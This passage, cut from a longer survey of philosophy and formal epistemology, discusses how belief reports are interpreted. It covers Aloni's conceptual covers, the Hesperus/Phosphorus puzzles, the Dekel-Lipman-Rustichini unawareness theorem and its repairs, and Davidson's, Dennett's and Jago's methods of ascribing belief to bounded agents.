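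Aloni applies this to a story of Quine's. Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and takes him for a spy. He has also seen a respectable grey-haired man at the beach and is sure that man isn't a spy. Both men are Bernard Ortcutt. Aloni's model has the actual world w₀ and one world w₁ that represents what Ralph believes. It also has a second man, Porcutt, who is a spy at both worlds, while Ortcutt is a spy at neither. Ortcutt is both the man in the hat and the man on the beach at w₀. At w₁ he is still the man on the beach, but Porcutt is the man in the hat.

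To decide whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy, we take whichever concept in the cover picks out Ortcutt at w₀ and check whether the person it picks out at w₁ is a spy there. If the cover contains "the man in the brown hat", that person is Porcutt, and the answer is yes. If it contains "the man on the beach", that person is Ortcutt, and the answer is no. No cover contains both concepts, because both pick out Ortcutt at w₀. We can therefore say both that Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy and that he believes Ortcutt not to be one, without attributing a contradiction to him, provided we change covers between the two reports.

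If we leave out w₀, the two concepts do form a cover, and it is the only one. With n objects and k worlds there are (n!)ᵏ⁻¹ covers, which is 1 when k is 1. Ralph has no doubts, so his belief set contains one world and he has only one way to identify the two men. We have a choice because we compare his beliefs with the facts. The card player, however, has two worlds in her belief set, so she has two ways of identifying the cards even before anyone else comments on what she knows.

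Kripke's puzzle about belief has the same structure as Ralph's case. Pierre, who grew up in France, accepts "Londres est jolie" because of what he has heard about the city. He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English there, and rejects "London is pretty", not realising that this is the same city. If the disquotation principle holds and translation preserves truth, Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. Yet he has made no logical error. Aloni makes both reports true by using two covers, one that identifies London as the city he knows as "Londres" and another that identifies it as the city he knows as "London".

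Aloni's treatment requires reading "London" in the first report as the reporter's word for the city, because Pierre himself would not put the belief that way. Kripke thought the report was true even as a description from Pierre's point of view. Aloni disagrees, because opacity blocks replacing "Londres" with "London" inside a belief. Tancredi and Sharvit leave the puzzle open, since an answer in their framework would need an account of how translation between languages affects interpretation.

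David Kaplan's example of the shortest spy shows why the concepts used to identify people must be restricted to a cover. Ralph believes that there are spies and that no two are the same height, so he believes that the shortest spy is a spy, but he has no particular suspect. If any concept were allowed, it would follow that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, which is supposed to be information that would interest the FBI. Kaplan's remedy was to allow only concepts that are suitably vivid for the believer. Aloni argues that no list of suitable concepts works on every occasion. For example, a college registrar tells Susan to ask for more money from home, and Susan's mother says, "He must think I am rich." Her remark is acceptable once she explains it, even though the registrar has no idea who she is and can think of her only as Susan's mother. "He must think I am your mother"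 is not acceptable, though it relies on the same concept.

Aloni's rules allow a cover that contains "the shortest spy" or "Susan's mother". She relies on principles of conversation to rule it out where necessary. Speakers avoid changing covers and try to say things that are true and informative. With a cover that contains "Susan's mother", the remark about being rich is informative, but the remark about being Susan's mother becomes trivial. These principles explain the contrast well enough, but much of the explanation now depends on them, since the semantics alone would allow both remarks to be true.

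### Belief sets that depend on context

Mark Crimmins and John Perry suggested in 1989 that the context of a belief report supplies a way of thinking that no word in the sentence mentions. Lederman (2021), in *Fine-grained semantics for attitude reports*, explains how this could help with names. Suppose that Plato pointed at Venus every night and said that Hesperus was visible and Phosphorus never was. "Plato believed Hesperus was visible in the evening" and "Plato believed Phosphorus was visible in the evening" might mean the same, and so be true in exactly the same contexts. But the name "Hesperus" suggests a context in which both are true, while "Phosphorus" suggests one in which both are false.

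Stern builds the idea into possible-worlds semantics by making the accessibility relation R, and with it the belief set, depend on a way of believing. His clause, with the technical details removed, is:

"a believes that φ" is true at w in context v if and only if φ is true at every u such that wRₓu, where x is the way of believing that v and φ determine

This gives him an answer to Soames's argument, which derives an apparently false claim about the ancients by swapping "Phosphorus" for "Hesperus" in a description of what they believed. Let P be the content of "'Hesperus' refers to Hesperus and 'Phosphorus' refers to Phosphorus". On Soames's premises, swapping the names where they appear unquoted doesn't change this content. But the new sentence may be associated with a different way of believing. If B₁ and B₂ are the belief sets for the two ways, B₁ can be a subset of P when B₂ is not.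 The first report is then true and the second false, so the second step of Soames's argument fails.

Stern can keep Soames's premises, except that belief now relates a person to a content and a way of believing it. To guarantee that someone who believes "P and Q" also believes "P", he needs a further condition, that the worlds accessible for "P" are all among those accessible for "P and Q". (He prints the inclusion the other way round, which does not give the result.)

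Stern anticipates the objection that he has let the wording of a report determine its truth and merely renamed wordings "ways of believing". He replies that two wordings can select the same way of believing. But he leaves open what ways of believing are and when they differ. So he has shown how the ancients could fail to believe P under one description, but has not yet explained why they did.

The extra parameter can't help with sentences that are true at every world. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is such a sentence if both names are rigid, so on Stern's theory the ancients believed it whatever their way of believing. He recommends explaining away the impression that they did not. Stern also says that different ways of believing separate Max's belief that Goldbach's conjecture is true from a belief that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. But if that arithmetical claim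 is true at every world in the domain, it is true at every world in any belief set, so Max believes it. To avoid this result, Stern would have to add worlds where the claim is not true, such as the incomplete worlds that his framework permits.

Lederman finds a related fault in a version of the contextual approach that Orin Percus and Uli Sauerland developed for linguistics. In their theory, the context makes certain descriptions of an object salient, and a belief report is true if the person believes the claim under some choice of salient descriptions. If even one description of Venus is salient, "Plato did not believe that Hesperus is Phosphorus" is false, because we can use that description for both names, and Plato certainly believed that the planet visible in the evening is the planet visible in the evening. The report is therefore true only when no descriptions at all are salient, but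 in such a context it would also be true that Plato did not believe Athens was a city. Lederman prefers to give "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" different semantic values, though he is open to the view that the sentence has no true reading.

Aloni avoids the problem by using a different cover for each name, so that the two variables stand for different concepts of Venus. She can also represent someone who positively believes that Hesperus and Phosphorus are distinct, which Stern cannot do while he treats both names as rigid.

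Jeremy Goodman and Harvey Lederman proposed another contextual theory in 2021. As Stern presents it, each person has a "belief-box", a set of sentences in the language of thought that she believes. The context supplies a perspective, which is also a set of such sentences. A report that she believes P is true if some sentence in both sets has P as its content. For example, the only sentences in Plato's belief-box with the content that Venus was visible in the evening might present Venus as the evening planet. If the perspective includes only sentences that present Venus as the morning planet, the report that Plato believed Venus was visible in the evening is false in that context. Stern objects that the theory doesn't explain why a given sentence is in the box. He would rather determine belief by what is true at the accessible worlds.

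### Whether the belief varies or only the report

Relativists can say that when a change in the conversation turns a report of Ralph's belief from true to false, only the report has changed. Similarly, if two people face each other, one can truly say that a lamp is on the left and the other that it is on the right, without the lamp moving. This is a reply to the objection that relativism seems to make Ralph lose a belief because other people have changed the subject, which would be absurd and would leave his beliefs unable to explain what he does.

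An example of Andrea Bonomi's, which Aloni discusses, makes this reply plausible. Leo believes that his friend Ugo has climbed the Cervino. At the theatre he sees another friend, Pio, wearing Ugo's jacket, takes him for Ugo, and says, "That person has climbed the Cervino." He then congratulates him. If someone asks why, "Leo believes that Pio has climbed the Cervino" is a reasonable answer. Two months later, the same sentence would be a misleading account of Leo's opinions, since he knows that Pio hates climbing. Leo has not changed his mind about anything relevant in the meantime, but we now need to identify Pio as the friend Leo knows by name rather than as the man he saw that evening.

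Aloni's theory fits this reply well. Her model fixes the worlds, the objects and the belief set, and the context affects only which cover we use. The facts about Leo include what he believes under each cover, so two reporters who use different covers need not disagree about him. But this independence from the reporter holds only within the model, and somebody has already decided that the model should distinguish worlds by who is wearing a jacket or a brown hat. Someone who defends a single set of possibilities for every believer could accept everything Aloni says about covers, because her examples count against a single way of identifying objects but leave open whether there is a single right domain.

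Goodman and Lederman can give the reply just as directly, because the belief-box does not change with the context. The perspective affects only which of the box's contents we can use in a report. But they then need an independent account of what puts a sentence in the box.

Stern's case is less simple because the accessible worlds themselves change. In his theory, it can be true that the ancients believed that "Hesperus" referred to Hesperus, and also true that they believed it did not refer to Phosphorus, although both reports concern the same planet. No single belief set makes both reports true. Stern can still say that the ancients stayed the same if he identifies their state with the whole function from ways of believing to sets of worlds, and lets context determine which value is relevant. This resembles Stalnaker's proposal that a person has several belief sets, but Stalnaker ties each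 set to situations in which it guides her actions. Stern has no comparable account of what each value does for the believer, so his formal theory is compatible with the reply but gives it little support.

Tancredi and Sharvit's theory makes a belief report depend most heavily on other people. If the teacher forgot that 1+4 = 5, he could no longer infer that Mary believes 2+2 = 5, though nothing about Mary would have changed. They can explain this because they deny that the words after "believes" ever identify one of the believer's internal beliefs. Mary's beliefs are in her head, but the report also draws on someone else's beliefs. Their formal clause, however, refers only to the beliefs that the judge takes Mary to have, according to an evaluator. If two evaluators disagree about what those are, neither evaluator's model has special authority.

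What Hal says does not identify his internal belief either. Tancredi and Sharvit list four beliefs he might be expressing with "26 is prime". They differ in whether "prime", "26", both or neither keeps Hal's understanding of the word when someone else accepts the belief. All four amount to the same claim when Hal accepts them, but to different claims when anyone else does. The reply works only if there is a fact about which of the four he has.

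## Choosing the interpretation when the agent's ignorance is unknown

Whichever theory of belief reports we prefer, we need a domain to apply it to a particular person, and the right domain depends on which distinctions she draws. But we often build the model to find out what she has and hasn't noticed. If we leave out a distinction that she does draw, her sensible answers look contradictory. If we include one she doesn't draw, the model represents her as undecided about a question that has never occurred to her.

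Marti runs into this circle early. In his simplest account, the interpreter knows only which sentences the subject accepts. Any set of sentences that contains all its logical consequences then fits some model, because we can build the worlds out of the subject's sentences. Such a model is useless because we can't tell from it whether it is raining at the worlds in the subject's belief set. Marti therefore has the interpreter choose the domain in advance and specify which facts hold at each world. The model is then informative, but only about possibilities the interpreter has already thought of.

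### Three models of a stargazer

Suppose that on an evening when Venus is in the sky, a woman accepts "Hesperus is visible" and rejects "Phosphorus is visible", where rejecting a sentence means accepting its negation. By Marti's rule, she accepts a sentence if and only if it is true throughout her belief set. At least three models suggest themselves:

| Model | Worlds | What "Phosphorus" names | Belief set | Diagnosis |
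|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-planet | Venus is visible or not (2) | Venus | empty | She contradicts herself |
| Two-body | The evening body is visible or not, and so is the morning body (4) | the morning body | the world where only the evening body is visible | She is coherent but doesn't know that the bodies are identical |
| Mars | Venus is visible or not, and so is Mars (4) | Mars | the world where only Venus is visible | She is coherent and uses a name differently |

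In the one-planet model, both sentences are true at just one of the two worlds, v, where Venus is visible. Accepting the first sentence requires the stargazer's belief set B to contain no world except v, and rejecting the second requires B to exclude v, so B must be empty. But someone with an empty belief set accepts every sentence, so the stargazer should also accept "Hesperus is not visible". If she doesn't accept it, the model doesn't fit her.

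Marti finds the same problem with someone who doesn't accept "The morning star is the evening star", and concludes that an interpreter shouldn't simply assume that he knows what a speaker's sentences mean.

Marti requires the domain to include the actual world, which the two-body model leaves out because there is actually only one planet. We can fix this by adding the two worlds of the one-planet model, for a total of six. Her belief set doesn't change, because the two sentences are both true or both false at each added world, and her answers rule that out. She therefore counts as believing that the bodies are distinct, even if she has never thought to compare them.

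Written as (W, B, I), the two four-world models are the same. Each has four points and two sentences, each sentence is true at two of the points, and the belief set is the point where the first sentence is true and the second false. They differ only in what we take the points to stand for. Marti shows how to put this into the formalism with a second interpretation function, which assigns sets of worlds to the interpreter's own sentences. But nothing the subject accepts constrains that function. To choose between the models, we have to observe her in circumstances that we can describe for ourselves:

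| What is in the sky | If the two-body model is right | If the Mars model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Venus alone, in the evening | accepts "Hesperus is visible" only | accepts "Hesperus is visible" only |
| Venus alone, before dawn | accepts "Phosphorus is visible" only | accepts "Hesperus is visible" only |
| Mars alone | rejects both | accepts "Phosphorus is visible" only |

Mars is the better test, because the prediction for Venus before dawn in the last column assumes that she recognises the planet at a different hour and in a different part of the sky. She might use "Phosphorus" for Mars and also fail to recognise Venus, and then she would reject both sentences. We could also tell her that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If the two-body model is right, this tells her something new about the sky, and if she believes us she should start accepting "Phosphorus is visible" this evening. If the Mars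 model is right, she should think that we are wrong about astronomy or that we use the name for something else.

Marti gives an example of how such observations narrow down a sentence's meaning. In his three-world domain of rain and raindrops, a subject is standing in the rain, believes that it is raining, and accepts a sentence p. So p must be true in the rainy world, but it may be true or false in each of the other two, which leaves four candidate meanings. Later she is on a sunny beach and has no idea whether there are raindrops on some distant window. If she doesn't accept p there, p is false in at least one of the two worlds without rain, and three candidates remain. If she accepts "not p", p can only mean that it is raining.

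The procedure requires us to know the agent's belief set in each situation, as a subset of the domain we have chosen. This causes no problem in the beach example, but it does when the stargazer sees Venus before dawn. In the two-body model she believes that the morning body is visible, and in the Mars model she believes that Venus is visible, so we would be describing her perception in the terms of one of the models we wanted to test. A larger domain, with worlds for every combination of the evening body, the morning body and Mars, would let us state both hypotheses in the same terms, but we could construct it only if we had already thought of Mars.

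Evidence can sometimes show that a domain is too coarse. Marti imagines a domain of three worlds, in which a man is 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 metres tall respectively. The subject can see that he is 1.8 metres tall, so her belief set contains only that world. Every sentence is either true or false there, so she should accept either "The man is tall" or its negation. But a real speaker might accept neither. Marti therefore splits that world into two copies in which the man has the same height but "tall" applies to him in only one.

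A domain that is too fine is harder to detect. If a woman has never thought about whether her bag contains an umbrella, we can give her a belief set that includes both worlds where it does and worlds where it doesn't, and nothing she says about the weather will conflict with that. We would give the same belief set to someone who has wondered about the umbrella and can't remember whether it's there.

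In a footnote, Tancredi and Sharvit briefly consider a hearer who knows that Hal called 26 prime but not that he uses the word for numbers one less than a cube. They suggest that the utterance restricts the conditions he might associate with the word but does not single one out. For example, someone who hears Hal say that 26 has exactly four factors and is prime can exclude "has exactly two factors", but not "is one less than a cube" or "is even". These two conditions differ on whether he would call 63 prime, because it is one less than 4³ but odd.

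Tancredi and Sharvit think this kind of restriction matters for how people acquire concepts in general, but say they will ignore it throughout. That is reasonable in a paper about the meaning of "believe", but it means their formal clause can't be applied until someone has chosen a candidate. For the stargazer, the restriction would also have to cover the domain, because "names Mars" and "names the morning body" are different candidates only in a domain where Mars and the morning body are distinct.

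### The unawareness theorem

The woman who has never thought about her umbrella is unaware of a possibility, whereas the one who can't remember is uncertain. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) illustrates unawareness with a man who commissions a house and doesn't foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. (The case comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who had overlooked this about his own house.) The man doesn't know that the regulations forbid the driveway, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know it.

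Economists call the domain a state space, written Ω, and a proposition an event. At each state ω the agent considers a set of states P(ω) possible, and she knows an event E if P(ω) ⊆ E. Let K(E) be the set of states at which she knows E and U(E) the set at which she is unaware of it, and let ¬ before a set stand for all the states outside that set.

Some economists had hoped to represent unawareness by letting an agent miss the significance of what she observes. Dekel and colleagues use a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story to show the problem with this approach. At state a, a human intrudes and the dog barks. At b, a dog intrudes and the cat howls. At c, there is no intruder and no noise. Watson understands the noises but draws no conclusion from silence, so the states he considers possible are P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}. At c he doesn't know that there is a human intruder,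 doesn't know that he doesn't know, and so on at every further level.

If we define unawareness as this complete lack of knowledge, Watson is unaware of {a} only at c, so the event of his being unaware of it is {c}. But he always knows that he doesn't know {c}, so he is never unaware of {c}. At c he is therefore unaware of the human intruder, yet aware of the event that he is unaware of the intruder.

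To exclude such results, Dekel and colleagues don't define U at all. They allow any U that satisfies three axioms:

- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). If she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅. She never knows, of a specific event, that she is unaware of it.
- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If she is unaware of E, she is unaware of being unaware of it.

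They then add necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, the familiar property of possible-worlds models that an agent knows whatever is true at all states. It follows that she is never unaware of anything:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The first step uses AU introspection, and the second applies plausibility to the event U(E). By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is all of Ω. By necessitation, she knows Ω at every state, so there is no state at which she is unaware of E.

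We can follow the proof with the man and his driveway. If he is unaware of the regulations, he is unaware of his own unawareness, and so he doesn't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware of them. But "he doesn't know that he is unaware of the regulations" is true at every state in the model, so by necessitation he knows it.

Giving up necessitation isn't enough, because the models also have monotonicity (closure under implication), and Dekel and colleagues show that with monotonicity alone, an agent who is unaware of anything knows nothing. Some models without either property allow non-trivial unawareness. Dekel and colleagues reject these too, because they allow an agent to be aware of a statement without knowing obvious tautologies about it, such as that it implies itself. If we require agents to know these tautologies, an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

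The proof never assumes that what the agent knows is true, so it also works for belief if the axioms hold for belief. KU introspection is a little less secure for belief, because Dekel and colleagues defend it partly by saying that nobody can falsely know that she is unaware of something. People can have false beliefs about themselves.

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the use of each state as both the analyst's and the agent's description of a way the world might be. If the agent is unaware of the driveway rule, her descriptions should leave it out, although the analyst's include it. Marti's interpreter also uses one domain for both purposes.

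### Does the theorem rule out standard models?

In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2015) accept the proof but object that it requires the axioms to hold at every state. Some states may be in the model only to represent what the agent considers possible, and the arguments for the axioms don't apply to those.

A slight variant of their counter-example has three states, α, β and γ, and only α represents a situation that the modeller wants to describe. At α the agent considers all three states possible, at β only β, and at γ only γ. At α and β she is unaware of every event that contains β but not γ, and she is aware of every other event. Necessitation holds at every state. At α all three axioms hold and she is unaware of {α, β}. The axioms fail at β, where she knows exactly which event she is unaware of.

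Fritz and Lederman see no need to explain β except by what it contributes at α. This is mathematically legitimate, but it has a drawback for an ascriber, who can no longer think of every point in the belief set as a way things might be for all the agent believes.

They also prove a triviality result of their own, whose assumptions have to hold at only one state. Suppose that an agent who is aware of "not p" is also aware of p, and that an agent who is aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q. If she is aware of some event E, she is also aware of Ω, because E = E ∩ Ω. She is therefore aware of Ω's complement, ∅. Since ∅ = ∅ ∩ F for any event F, she is aware of every event.

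Fritz and Lederman answer this by rejecting the assumption about "and" for two kinds of awareness: attending to something and having the concepts to think of it. In a standard model, "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" and "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" express the same empty event. Someone can have the concepts for the first sentence without a concept of a black hole. The assumption is more plausible for a third kind of awareness, the ability to process a sentence.

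They also doubt plausibility as an axiom about attention. You know that there are more than four stars in the universe, but you probably weren't attending to the number of stars before reading this sentence. Similarly, Inspector Gregory had the concepts but hadn't been attending, so he understands at once when Holmes points out that the dog did nothing in the night. Whether an axiom is right therefore depends on which of these conditions we want to ascribe, and evidence of one may not be evidence of the others.

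In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) also keeps the standard model. He argues that necessitation can't be used to refute the model, because an agent with non-trivial unawareness would violate it anyway, and he proposes a revised version. Dekel and colleagues' result that doesn't assume necessitation implies that the revised model must also give up either one of the three axioms or both monotonicity and guaranteed knowledge of the obvious tautologies.

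### What the repairs require us to know

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed adding an awareness set of sentences to the model, alongside the agent's belief set B. She explicitly believes a sentence φ only if B ⊆ I(φ) and φ is in the awareness set. If two sentences are true at the same worlds but only one is in the awareness set, she can explicitly believe that one and not the other. In a passage that Fritz and Lederman quote, Fagin and Halpern suggest that a sentence might belong in the awareness set if she can compute whether it is true within some limit of time or memory.

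The list can only remove beliefs. It can stop the stargazer from believing every sentence when her belief set is empty, but if "Hesperus is visible" and its negation are both on the list, she still believes both. Someone also has to write the list. Hadley (1988), in *A Process-Oriented, Intensional Model of Knowledge and Belief*, observes that awareness is the only practical precondition of belief that the model includes. For example, a robot might derive a formula from its other beliefs but not commit to it until it has completed a consistency check. Hadley's own model tracks which formulas an agent has derived, questioned, accepted and retracted. He hopes it shows vividly how many assumptions we need even to conjecture that an agent has a particular belief at a particular time.

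Dekel and colleagues sketch a different repair, in which the agent's states can leave questions open. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops an idea of this kind for several agents, using linked state spaces with richer and poorer vocabularies. Suppose a rich space describes both the soil under the planned driveway and the city regulations, while a poor one describes only the soil. At the rich state "dry soil, driveway forbidden", the man building the house considers two states possible, "dry soil" and "wet soil", both in the poor space. He is uncertain about the soil but unaware of the rule, because in those states it is neither true nor false that the driveway is forbidden.

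This blocks the proof at the step that identified ¬K(U(E)) with Ω. "He doesn't know that he is unaware of the rule" is now true at the rich state but has no truth value at the poor ones, so necessitation doesn't give him knowledge of it. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) also uses partial descriptions, ordered by how much they specify, but it represents awareness with a separate correspondence on the states instead of defining it in terms of knowledge.

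But we have to specify which vocabulary each agent has at each state. Fritz and Lederman's positive proposal needs much the same information. At each state, they divide the state space into cells, and the agent is aware of an event if it is a union of whole cells. In a model for the driveway case, "the soil is dry" would be a union of cells and "the driveway is forbidden" would cut across them. These models let us represent an agent's unawareness consistently once we know what it is, but they don't give us a way to find it.

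We could ask the man about the regulations, but the question would make him aware of them. We could also check his contract. If it has no clause about the driveway, he may have been unaware of the regulations, or he may have thought of them and decided that the risk was too small to write down.

The repairs also assume that the modeller is better informed than the agent. The richest space contains the distinctions we know about, and we represent the agent by removing some of them. If she draws a distinction that we don't, we can't represent it this way. Suppose a tea taster says that one cup comes from the spring harvest and another doesn't, but we can't tell the cups apart and wouldn't think to look for a difference. We would probably record her as accepting and rejecting the same sentence about the same tea. An interpreter who used the one-planet model and had never heard that "Hesperus"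 and "Phosphorus" might name different things would make the same mistake.

### Imputing a theory to the believer

A method of representing beliefs can also credit the agent with ideas that belong to the person who designed it. Barnden (1986), in *Imputations and Explications*, imagines an AI program that translates English into logic and has no symbol for "boiling". It represents "the water is boiling" as "the water is bubbling and very hot, and it is giving off a white mist". That may be perfectly adequate for facts about water. But the program then represents "Mike believes that the water is boiling" as:

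B(mike, bubbling(w) ∧ very-hot(w) ∧ ∃m(white-mist(m) ∧ give-off(w, m)))

Mike may have thought only "it's boiling" and been too preoccupied to make the connection to mist. The program has no way to represent a Mike who believes that the water is boiling but hasn't thought about mist. Barnden gives it a rule that people who believe there is mist in a room with a painting will remove the painting, and it infers from the formula that Mike will take the painting down.

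Barnden thinks the harm depends on what the representation is for. A program or person trying to anticipate Mike can usually make the imputation without harm, provided they treat it as a guess they can withdraw when necessary. But if a theorist offers the same formula as the objective meaning of the report, and the formula misstates Mike's belief, the theory is incorrect, even if people would rarely notice the error.

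Adding a symbol for "boiling" solves the problem in this case. Barnden is more worried about reports of beliefs about beliefs, where the theorist is analysing "believes" itself. Suppose a scheme analyses believing as standing in a certain relation to a quoted sentence. Its natural rendering of "Ann believes that Mike believes that the water is boiling" is that Ann believes Mike stands in that relation to a quoted sentence, although she may have no theory of what believing is.

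Possible-worlds models avoid one version of the problem, because a set of worlds isn't built out of concepts of bubbling or mist. But the problem returns with the choice of domain. If every world in the domain with boiling water also has mist, Mike believes that there is mist, and the painting comes down as before. What we use the model for also matters in the stargazer's case. Either of the four-world models will do if we only want to know whether she thinks Hesperus is up this evening, but if we ask her to wake us when Phosphorus rises, we need to know which planet she will wake us for.

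### Not knowing the right model, and there being none

When several models fit what someone has said, one of them may be right without our knowing which (uncertainty), or nothing may make one right and the others wrong (indeterminacy). Marti separates the two when he considers an interpreter who fails to notice some of the sentences a subject accepts. That interpreter is uncertain about the subject because he has missed some data, and Marti doesn't think a theory of interpretation should have to make up for that. But if everything the subject accepts fits several models that ascribe different beliefs to her, closer attention wouldn't help.

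The stargazer could be in either position. Suppose she would have accepted "Phosphorus is visible" on seeing Mars, but clouds roll in and nobody ever asks her again. If what she would have said counts, the Mars model is right, but we can no longer find out. Suppose instead that she learned the name yesterday from a friend who told her only that Phosphorus isn't up tonight, and that she would be equally unsure whether she was seeing Phosphorus if we showed her Mars or the planet visible before dawn. Then nothing about her own use of the name favours the Mars model over the two-body model.

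Marti considers the view that meanings depend on facts outside the agent, either causal chains or how other people in her community use a word. On this view, if her friend's "Phosphorus" traces back to Venus, then hers refers to Venus too. But this doesn't determine what she believes. She still accepts one sentence and rejects the other, so if both names refer to Venus at every world, her belief set is empty, as it was in the one-planet model.

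Marti's borderline case of the man who is 1.8 metres tall raises the same issue for predicates. If a speaker accepts neither "The man is tall" nor its negation, we can't tell from that alone whether she is uncertain about the facts that determine what "tall" applies to, or whether those facts don't settle whether he is tall, in which case she has nothing to be uncertain about.

The unawareness theorem is sometimes a reason to change the kind of model, but it isn't evidence of indeterminacy. It can be true that the man building his house has never thought about the regulations, even though a standard model that satisfies the axioms at every state can't represent this. A long failure to distinguish two models also doesn't show that neither is right, because we may not have thought of the observation that would distinguish them. For example, someone who had left Mars out of the domain would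 have had no reason to wait for it to rise.

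## How far behaviour and assumed rationality fix the interpretation

We can often find out what a stranger believes by listening to her, provided we know what her sentences mean. If we already know what she believes, we can work out what a sentence means by noting when she accepts it. A radical interpreter knows neither and must infer both from what she says. He can offset any change in the meaning he gives a sentence by changing the belief he ascribes to her, and the new pair will fit what she said as well as the old one did.

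Quine raised the problem in 1960 under the name "radical translation", Davidson developed it in a series of essays from 1973, and Lewis published a version in 1974. They gave the interpreter different evidence. According to Marti, Quine allowed the interpreter the stimulation of the subject's senses and her verbal behaviour, and Davidson allowed anything publicly observable, including which sentences she holds true. Lewis allowed every fact about her as a physical system, including the state of her brain, but his interpreter also has to find her desires.

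Desires matter because actions are as ambiguous as speech. In an example of Marti's, a woman leaves the house in her rain jacket rather than her pullover. She may expect rain, or think rain unlikely but hate getting wet in a pullover, or simply like the colour of the jacket. Decision theorists connect beliefs and desires to choices by assuming that she takes the option with the highest expected utility. Marti's principle that someone accepts a sentence if and only if she believes what it expresses similarly connects beliefs and meanings to the sentences she accepts. Either principle can rule out combinations that don't fit her behaviour, but an interpreter needs something more to choose among those that do.

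### Charity and the intentional stance

Davidson added the principle of charity. The interpreter records which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. He then assigns meanings that make her right, in his own view, as often as is plausible, starting with sentences that she accepts at some times and not at others. If she accepts "Pui pui" whenever it rains and stops accepting it when the rain stops, he takes it to mean that it is raining rather than that it is dry. Once he has meanings for enough sentences, he can recognise particular mistakes and revise his first guesses. Davidson recommended charity because the interpreter can't infer her beliefs from her circumstances unless he assumes that she is mostly right about what is in front of her.

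Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a procedure for prediction. Jago (2006), in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, quotes Dennett's description of it, which has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing whose behaviour we want to predict as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
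4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

For the second step, Dennett recommends treating the agent as believing all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. He regards belief as objective, but thinks we can detect it only by adopting this strategy and seeing how well it predicts. This is a form of interpretationism. None of the four steps requires the agent to be human, so philosophers also apply the strategy to machines.

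Interpreters who use charity or the intentional stance ascribe to an agent the beliefs she ought to have. Other philosophers ascribe the beliefs they would have in her position. Jago points out that this second method works only as well as the interpreter's abilities match the agent's. For example, a strong chess player may find a novice's move incomprehensible and still be sure that the novice thought it was a good one.

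### Agents with limited time to think

Jago's main objection is that Dennett's method ascribes too many beliefs. Suppose a chess player could win with a certain series of moves, but he has little time, can't look that far ahead, and loses. He knows the rules and can see the board, so his experience has in a sense made the winning moves available to him. Dennett's method predicts that he will play them. It also predicts that any first-year student who wants to give true answers will do very well in a logic exam.

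Dennett had already answered a related objection from Stephen Stich about a newspaper vendor who gives the wrong change. If the vendor merely slipped, Dennett replied, we shouldn't look for beliefs that make the slip rational. Jago accepts this for the vendor but not for the chess player, who can explain his move by saying that he ran out of time. Supposing that the player saw the winning moves and wanted to lose would protect the prediction and fit the game, but it is a poor explanation of someone who sat down to play and is annoyed at the result.

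Dennett suggests beginning with perfect rationality and revising downwards as necessary. Jago doubts that anyone has a principled way to do this. One proposal is to remove the beliefs that need the longest justifications. But someone who believes P, Q and "if P then Q" may have inferred Q from the other two, or may have started with Q and inferred the conditional from it. Her beliefs are the same either way, so we can't tell from them how much reasoning we have credited her with. Jago also notes that a mathematician may reason much further in her own field than in another.

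He therefore builds upwards. We start with a set B₀ of minimal beliefs, which come directly from what the agent has observed. We choose the rules of inference that we expect her to use, and draw a tree in which each step adds one sentence that follows from earlier ones by one of the rules. We then look for the smallest set of sentences that would explain her behaviour if she believed them, and count the steps needed to reach it. If that number is δ, we credit her with whatever she could infer in δ steps:

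Bel φ if and only if ♦ᵟφ holds at the root of the tree

Here ♦φ means that some single step leads to a state containing φ, and ♦ᵟ is δ of these operators in a row. Suppose a commuter reads that the 8:10 train is cancelled. She already believes that if it is cancelled the 8:25 will be full, and that if the 8:25 is full she will miss her meeting. She walks to where it is easiest to board on the platform. One application of modus ponens gives her the belief that the 8:25 will be full, which explains the walk, so δ is 1. She would need a second step to conclude that she will miss her meeting. We don't ascribe that belief to her, which fits her not having phoned anyone.

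On this method, an agent can believe P and "if P then Q" without believing Q, if Q lies just past the limit. Jago compares this to drawing a sharp line between red and orange, and considers it acceptable. A more serious limitation is that δ depends on the rules we choose. Deriving the conditional that corresponds to modus tollens (inferring "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q") takes seven steps in his system, but would take fewer if modus tollens were a basic rule. Jago suggests choosing rules that match what people find easy, which requires psychological evidence that we can't get from the agent's behaviour on one occasion.

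The evidence can also leave open whether someone reasoned badly or started from a different premise. A student hears that he will fail if he doesn't work hard. He works hard, fails, and is surprised. He may have fallaciously inferred that he would pass, or he may have believed that hard work usually leads to a pass. Jago prefers the second explanation unless we have strong evidence for the first, so his method still presumes rationality, though less strongly than Dennett's does. His method also represents beliefs by sentences that the interpreter already understands, so it corrects the number of beliefs we ascribe to an agent whose language we know, but doesn't tell us how to begin interpreting a stranger who says "Pui pui".

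### When a model fits the behaviour

Marti wants his formal account to cover every pattern of behaviour that a subject might plausibly show, to leave at most one model for each pattern, and to assume nothing that a radical interpreter couldn't know. These aims conflict, because a richer class of models covers more behaviour but usually leaves more models that fit each pattern.

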